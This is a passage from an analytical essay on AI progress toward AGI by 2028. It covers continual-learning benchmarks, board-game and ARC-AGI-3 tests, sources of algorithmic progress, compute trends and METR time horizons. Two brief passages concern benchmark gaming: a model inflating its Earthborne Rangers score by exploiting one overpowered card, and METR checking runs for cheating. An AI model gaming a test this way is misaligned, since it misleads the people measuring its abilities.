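The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in the context window. More elaborate memory systems seldom did better. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% at $18.40 per run when it kept its full history, and 8.6% at $62.80 with ACE, a system that maintains a "playbook" of lessons. But Mem0, which picks out memories and retrieves the relevant ones, did as well as full history, with a gain of 20.2%. The margins of error were wide, at about nine points for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

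Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer and more expensive than Sonnet 4.6, gained only 19.5% with its full history. The margins of error overlap here too, but nothing suggests that the better model learned more.

The results also varied greatly from task to task. The programming tool Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting, but no system learned much from the clinical studies, where chance correlations seemed to mislead them. Systems often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. In the radio task, a transmitter can fall silent for many scans, so a system without memory will miss it. One set of results on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, apparently for this task, gives every system about 19.8 out of 90 without memory. GPT-5.4 reached 46.2 with its full history but stayed at 19.8 with ACE's playbook.

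Asawa and colleagues also separated gains from old and new knowledge. They measured stability, or how much old knowledge still helps, by the gain on the first task after a change, before the model has had feedback on the new conditions. They measured plasticity, or how well the model learns new information, by the gain on later tasks under those conditions. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, since it improved while conditions stayed the same but lost most of the benefit when they changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system, but it adapted less well to new information.

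These results are already somewhat dated. In late November the leaderboard still listed only the 12 systems from its launch, with no model newer than April 2026. Snorkel AI was still working on a human baseline for some of the tasks, so nobody can say yet whether people would gain far more than 25%. The longest sequence had 120 tasks, much less than a year of office work, and the researchers did not test any method that updates a model's weights.

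### Controlling how tasks are related

A gain near zero proves little if the earlier tasks contain nothing useful for the later ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, a framework by Shu and colleagues that addresses this by designing earlier tasks to produce a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working that the agent can reuse later. The tasks cover coding, research and reasoning. If an agent solves the earlier task but works everything out again in the later one, it has failed to transfer what it learned. The framework also separates learning new skills from keeping old ones, because an agent may start to apply irrelevant memories as its store of them grows.

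*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* applies the same approach to machine-learning research. Each task is a whole research project in which the agent forms hypotheses, edits and runs code, and picks a final solution within a fixed budget. The researchers measure whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it tries and how well it does.

Two other benchmarks use longer sequences. *ContinualSkillBench* has five fields, each with 100 linked subtasks ordered by difficulty. Working through them in order generally improved performance, but the gain varied widely by model and field. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) simulates office work with realistic files and software, and an agent must pass each level to unlock the next. Based on the results, the researchers also called continual learning a key challenge for current agents.

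ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* reports more encouraging results. It tests agents on very long runs, during which they learn from the environment as they work. Average performance rose along an S-shaped curve, and the speed of learning appeared to double roughly every three months across successive generations of models. But a smooth average can hide tasks on which an agent never improves, and progress within one long task is different from carrying a lesson over to the next.

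### Practising a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. The models had probably seen little advice about the game in training. It also needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision could not easily explain a low score. The test covers the first five days of the game's story, which take an experienced player two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

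Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Models played the game up to 30 times, took notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human's 20 objectives. Scores had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models did better from the start.

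The models handled "fatigue" particularly badly. In this game, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. A player making random moves takes 3.5 points per round and lasts 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points and lasted 7.7 rounds. The models also tried few different decks, even though the strongest might allow twice the score of the weakest and they could use most of their games to experiment.

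Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide by an experienced player, which helped them complete 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. Part of the gap therefore arose because the models could not discover a good strategy, but they also had trouble carrying one out.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current test, in which a model plays eight practice games and then two scored ones, and the better scored game counts. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this result with a separate run of only two games, with no practice. In July, the eight extra games made no difference or led to worse results. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more.

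Epoch AI also paid 15 people $30 an hour plus bonuses to play through a similar text interface for up to 60 hours. Some already knew the game. Two dropped out early, and the best player completed all 21 objectives. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, leading models have on average completed more objectives than the median participant and have sometimes matched the best.

Astra's first results showed again that a high score doesn't necessarily mean broad learning. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of the researcher's reports. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. Finding such a shortcut would be an excellent result in a real job, but in this test a single discovery could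 account for most of the score.

The gains of two or three objectives also call for some caution, because changing how the software handles memory can affect scores as much. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or about 2.8 objectives, when the software summarised its history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points.

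Extra practice also had little effect, so Epoch AI stopped running 18-game tests, although people can need dozens of games to master *Earthborne Rangers*. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark in July, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the ability it wants to measure.

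### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the latest set of puzzles from ARC Prize, the organisation co-founded by Chollet. It consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan a route to the goal. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with this baseline, so a model that wins by trying everything scores badly.

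Computation inside the model does not count as an action, so the score measures how much experience of the game a model needs. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, except that the score does not account for the practice a model had before the test.

Humans can solve every game, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so it is harder to match than the average performance.

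At the launch in March 2026, the leading models all scored under 1%. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* put Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37%. By September a model had almost reached the maximum, as ARC Prize's *Results* shows:

| Model | Date of result, 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
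| GPT-6 | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small get similar scores on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but their scores on the interactive games differ by 70 points. The ability to infer a rule from supplied examples is evidently not enough to find the rule by experiment. Differences in how ARC Prize connected the models to the games may also account for some of the gap.

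Astra, the version of GPT-6 that ARC Prize analysed, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

Astra kept track of each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. In a separate experiment that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze patrolled by guards, including a route finder, a model of the patrols and a tool that compared its predictions with what happened. These notes and programs are a world model in the ordinary sense, and Astra did not need the kind of network LeCun proposes to make them. The games follow fixed rules that fit easily into such notes, but much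 of the physical world does not.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model with fixed weights cannot learn anything substantial after training. They provide much less evidence about learning that has to last for months. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, and notes that the games have predictable mechanics and definite goals. OpenAI could also have had Astra practise on the 25 public games or on similar ones it built, so Astra may have learned how to approach games of this type even if it had never seen a particular game.

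### How long the earlier gaps lasted

Models took longest to do well on ARC-AGI-1. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the best score rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. At the end of that year o3, which OpenAI had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. That December, the best entry in ARC Prize's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and that the best competition entry reached 91.25% by December. Models took more than four years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, about 16 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3.

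A low score on a new test of this kind will therefore probably not last until the end of 2028. But all three tests come from one organisation, have published example puzzles and have answers that a computer can check, which makes them good targets for AI companies. Past progress on them is much weaker evidence about whether models can learn a particular manager's preferences.

### Why a model fails to learn

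A model that doesn't improve with experience may have a poor memory tool, may never have been trained on tasks that reward learning, or may need an algorithm that nobody has found. The evidence is clearest for memory, because researchers can change the memory tool without changing the model.

OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard software was discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn and gradually lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to all customers and were not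 developed for the test, though he noted that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less even.

ARC Prize now reports results under two setups. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by building a fuller agent system around it. The agent in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, and did not train any weights on the test games.

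Progress came from a much better model as well as better memory. On ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, and Astra scored 55 points higher in September. The scores can't show whether OpenAI used more suitable training tasks or a new algorithm.

In July, Epoch AI suspected that models struggled with *Earthborne Rangers* mainly because they lacked practice. It thought focused training could plausibly improve performance on such games, and that AI companies hadn't prioritized it. The later gains are consistent with that view, but they came from new models that differed from earlier ones in many ways.

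To separate the explanations, researchers could take one model that shows no gain and change only its memory, giving it either a complete record of its experience or notes written by an expert. If the expert's notes helped and the model's own notes did not, the model can use knowledge but cannot record it well. Exchanging notes between two models would test this further.

Next, the researchers would give two copies of the model equal amounts of extra training. One copy would practise on long sequences in which earlier tasks help with later ones, while the other would do the same tasks separately. Neither would train on the kind of work used in the final test. If the first copy showed a larger gain on unfamiliar work, such as a new company's accounts, the original model had lacked practice at learning. If it improved only on tasks like those it had practised, the training would have raised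 its benchmark scores without improving its ability to learn a new job.

To test for a missing algorithm, the researchers would give the better-trained copy their best memory tool and a sequence of thousands of tasks, far too long for its context window. They would compare it with a version that also updated its weights, given the same experience and computing power. If only that version kept improving without losing its older skills, notes and context would not be enough to replace learning in the weights. If neither did, the cause could be an undiscovered algorithm or too little practice of the right kind. Asawa and colleagues hope to extend their benchmark to methods that update weights, which would allow part of this comparison.

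The order of the steps matters because training affects which memory tools help a model. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their retained reasoning, so they do without a tool they have learned to use when it is removed. A model trained to keep good notes might do better with ARC Prize's standard software and gain little from OpenAI's settings. The researchers would therefore have to retest each memory tool after the extra training before attributing any remaining failure to a missing algorithm.

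## How much past progress came from algorithms, data and computing power

If current models lack an essential algorithm, the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 depends on how soon researchers find it. The history of language models gives some idea of how often researchers make large discoveries and how far AI can improve without them.

### Effective compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Effective compute is the number of these operations multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data.

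Suppose a developer uses four times as much training compute as last year, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3, or 12. It should get roughly the model that last year's methods would have produced with 12 times last year's compute. Two such years would multiply effective compute by 144.

Those growth rates were common assumptions in 2025, but current estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for efficiency. Multiplied together, these rates give 50-fold growth a year, or 2,500-fold over two years.

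The efficiency figure is very uncertain, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Effective compute would grow 100-fold in two years at the bottom of that range and more than 60,000-fold at the top.

Most estimates of efficiency gains come from comparing the training compute of older and newer models of similar ability. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could extrapolate from such a pair to a gain of 5¹² a year, or about 240 million-fold. A more believable comparison uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two to five times a year from that comparison.

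### Changes that work better at scale

In 2024 the standard view was that progress came steadily from many sources. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that efficiency had risen about 20,000-fold in nine years, and credited the transformer with a sevenfold gain. Efficiency gains multiply, so the transformer's share of the total is log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20%, which is equivalent to less than two years of progress at the average rate.

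In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the main kind of language network before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that all the changes together would cut the compute needed by a factor of 21.7, but the measured reduction was only a factor of 7.9.

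They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, whereas the later improvements to the transformer gave about the same saving at every size tested.

This means that estimates of algorithmic progress can include gains that came from using more compute. If a new method halves the compute needed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the factor it saves doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it saves a factor of 128 at 10²² FLOP. A company that adopted the method at 10¹⁶ FLOP and then only bought more chips would appear to have made 64-fold algorithmic progress by the time it reached 10²² FLOP, even though its algorithms hadn't changed.

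Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and all the smaller changes together contributed 2.6. The Chinchilla study contributed another 3.7 by correcting an earlier formula that had led developers to build networks too large for the amount of text they used. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360. On the same logarithmic scale as before, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%.

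The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 depends on the trend holding for another five powers of ten. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues take from the 2024 estimate, and they suggest that data selection may explain some of the difference.

### Data against architecture

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model was about a million times as efficient, yet both are transformers with fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from changes in training data.

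*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a study by Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a public collection of text and a published recipe for building and training a model. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, came from a far larger scrape of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model.

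Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and used five budgets in total, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the network's size to find the best one. At the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per weight, the largest budget is enough to train a model with roughly 290 million weights. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Patel estimated that the computing power cost up to perhaps $100,000.

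At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Doing both cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 per year. That is far less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two separate savings would give.

GPT-2 was already a transformer, so these results are consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Both experiments suggest that changes to the transformer's design since GPT-2 have saved fairly little compute. Patel and Han caution that these results understate the value of much architectural work, whose main purpose was to make it possible to train enormous networks. A technique that stops a run on 100,000 chips from breaking down saves almost no compute in a model small enough to train without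 it.

Data may also matter less in larger models. A small network has limited capacity and needs carefully selected text, while a large one has room for mediocre text too. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model if it leaves so little text that developers must repeat the same pages dozens of times in training. The largest runs in the study used about one fifty-millionth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The choice of test also affects the result. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because training on ordinary English prose leads to better scores on OLMES.

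Calling these gains "data" can also mislead, because researchers created UltraFineWeb by inventing a better way to choose among existing web pages. That method is an algorithm in the everyday sense, though not a new way for a model to learn. Better selection also has a limit, because most of the collections were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl. The study did not test whether synthetic data can extend that supply.

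Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher model, can save much more compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation is much better for reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than for producing new ones.

| Estimate | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
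|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to 2023 scale | 2.1× | Sensitive to the LSTM trend |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments on recipes and text, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) | Falling price of running open models at a fixed GPQA Diamond score, with hardware gains removed | 3.22× | 1.54× to 6.75× |
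| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including reinforcement learning | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Patel and Han's low figure has a narrow range because the range covers only error within their experiment, not uncertainty about larger models. Their study also excludes reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years. This exclusion could explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's figure, but there is too little public data to say how much.

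### The transformer

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary. It can't process the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999, which wastes chips designed to do many calculations at once. In 2014 translation researchers added attention, which gave these networks direct access to every word in the original sentence. The 2017 transformer paper kept attention but dropped the step-by-step reading, so a transformer can train on every position in a passage at the same time.

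Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was already three years old when the transformer appeared. The new finding was that a network could work without recurrence, which earlier models had been built around. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers already saw attention as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long passages.

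That makes 2015 a plausible date, but 2005 is too early because attention did not yet exist in this form and the transformer's advantage would have been much smaller with the computing power available then. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 compute levels.

Researchers quickly adopted the design, and OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT both used it in 2018. The public first used it on a large scale in search and translation, without noticing, and then in ChatGPT from late 2022. Patel points out that its inventors wanted to beat the best translation systems, and that it later proved good at predicting text and generating images. A forecaster who knew every detail of the paper in 2017 might still not have foreseen that it would lead to a general-purpose assistant.

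### Reasoning models

By 2022 researchers knew that large language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning was much older. OpenAI's o1 combined the two in September 2024. In an interview with Patel (2025), Douglas said that reinforcement learning in language models "has finally worked", though at that point the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics.

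Earlier attempts with weaker models had struggled because errors compound over many steps. If a problem takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves it about once in 1,250 attempts, so training has almost nothing to reward. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Millidge therefore attributes the success of reinforcement learning partly to better data, which had made pretrained models good enough to earn some rewards from the start. Epoch AI similarly thinks that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2.

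GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a team that pursued the idea with full resources might have had a reasoning model about a year before o1. An attempt in 2019 would probably have failed, and the researchers might have concluded that the idea was wrong.

Once the method behind reasoning models worked, it spread within months because developers could add it to models they already had. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on tests such as GPQA by about as much as they would have with roughly ten times more training compute, though they used more computation per answer. Companies had developed the method on school mathematics and simple programming, and it soon helped with other kinds of work. It took about two years to go from a published idea to a widely used product, compared with eight for attention.

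### Rare breakthroughs or many small gains

The transformer's 72% share is some evidence for the view that progress depends on rare breakthroughs. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu describe the past decade as a handful of large "unlocks": game playing, then fluent language, then abstract reasoning with coding and mathematics. Training compute grew by nine or ten powers of ten over the same period. If each unlock takes about three powers of ten, the current trend of fivefold growth a year would add only 1.4 powers of ten by the end of 2028, about half of what the next unlock would need.

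An estimate based on calendar time is similar. The 14 years from 2012 brought two major changes, the transformer and reasoning models. If such changes come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/7), or 25%. Counting the Chinchilla correction as a third raises it to 35%. Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb gave 18% by the end of 2028. Two or three events are too few to establish a reliable rate, and none of these figures is the chance of finding the particular ingredient AGI needs. They also assume that research continues at its historical pace, although AI now does a growing share of it.

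Between breakthroughs, developers got from GPT-2 to GPT-4 without a new learning principle, by improving their training text, stabilising larger training runs and buying more chips. This suggests that many small gains could add up to a great deal of progress in two years, even without a major discovery. But it supports AGI by 2028 only if better data and more compute can also fix the remaining weaknesses. Filtering web pages did not make GPT-4 reason reliably, and it is unlikely to enable a model to learn a job.

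The evidence fits a mixture of the two. Large changes account for much of the measured gain, but both test cases combined parts that researchers already had, and both needed enough compute to show their value. An algorithm for continual learning could therefore already exist in a paper whose small experiments look unremarkable. Hope's modest advantage at 1.3 billion weights is consistent with either that or a method that stops helping in larger models. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers can distinguish these cases only by running expensive experiments, so a shortage of compute would slow the search for ideas as well as their use.

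### Whether computing power can keep growing through 2028

The fivefold growth in training compute came from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Frontier runs should reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis, found almost the same rate, 3.55-fold, for the raw computing power of the systems that train frontier models.

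Chip production is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together still used only 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

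That leaves room for growth through most of the period to 2028. If two companies with 20% of the world's AI compute expand a third faster than the world total, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

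Spending on compute has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's is growing threefold. Chip performance per dollar also increases about 1.5-fold each year, although scarce supply pushed rental prices up by about 30% in early 2026.

Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so developers must already have started most of the sites that will train models in 2028. Since August 2024, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. The largest that Epoch AI lists for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. That is 2.5 times as much in 14 months, whereas the recent trend would give four times as much.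 Companies can make up some of the difference by training one model across several sites.

Construction has sometimes gone faster than expected. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* used Hyperion as an example of a project that would take four or five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030. Hyperion's main stage is now about two years ahead of that estimate.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 Epoch AI analysis, concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with electric power as the first constraint. Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold each year from there, it would reach 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2028, close to Epoch's estimated limit more than a year early. With 3.6-fold annual growth, it would reach about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then.

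These projections may matter less than they once did. As of mid-2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run with a public compute estimate, and companies disclose too little to confirm that the fivefold trend has continued. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and it attributes the improvement mainly to better data. Developers can also use new chips to run experiments or generate practice problems instead of doing one larger training run.

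Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* judged that compute, power and data could keep growing to the end of the decade. It named a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely causes of an interruption. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) expected growth in compute to slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factories reached their limits, and AI progress to slow only two or three years after that. This would leave progress to the end of 2028 largely unaffected.

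## Extrapolating measured capability to 2028

More computing power and better data matter for AGI only if they make models more capable. METR's time horizon measures part of what models can do in easily understood units, and it has grown steadily enough since 2019 for forecasters to extrapolate it to 2028. The meaning of the extrapolated figure depends on the tasks and success rate METR chooses.

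### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

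A model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A curve through those two points has a *b* of about 0.84. It gives a 24% chance of success on a 64-hour task and reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes or less. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

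A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so an experienced member of the team might need much less than two hours for a two-hour task.

### How fast the horizon has grown

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (early 2025), put the best models' 50% time horizon at around 50 minutes and found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was about five times shorter.

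Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated a doubling time of 3.5 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

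Even people close to the data were surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), writing as a member of METR's staff, describes a forecast she had made that January. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

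The estimates had also become very imprecise. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Mythos Preview with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Very long tasks were scarce, and METR (2026) had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 long tasks.

These problems affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift any forecast date by only about four months. The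 growth rate could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they should. The data needed to check this are not public.

Multiplying a task's human completion time by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have exaggerated the progress of models in 2023 and 2024, but it can't explain the fast growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and all their later gains came in the range where difficulty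 rises faster.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published new results on tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far AI can speed up its own development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would already be at the top of the range Cotra gave for the end of the year.

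The update also covers work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, says that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none useful, and that models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, an improvement on models a year ago, which were "clearly below the bar". That bar is presumably lower than designing an evaluation METR would use.

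Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Longer checkable tasks are hard to time, because METR has to pay several professionals for weeks of work on each one, and some of those professionals will fail.

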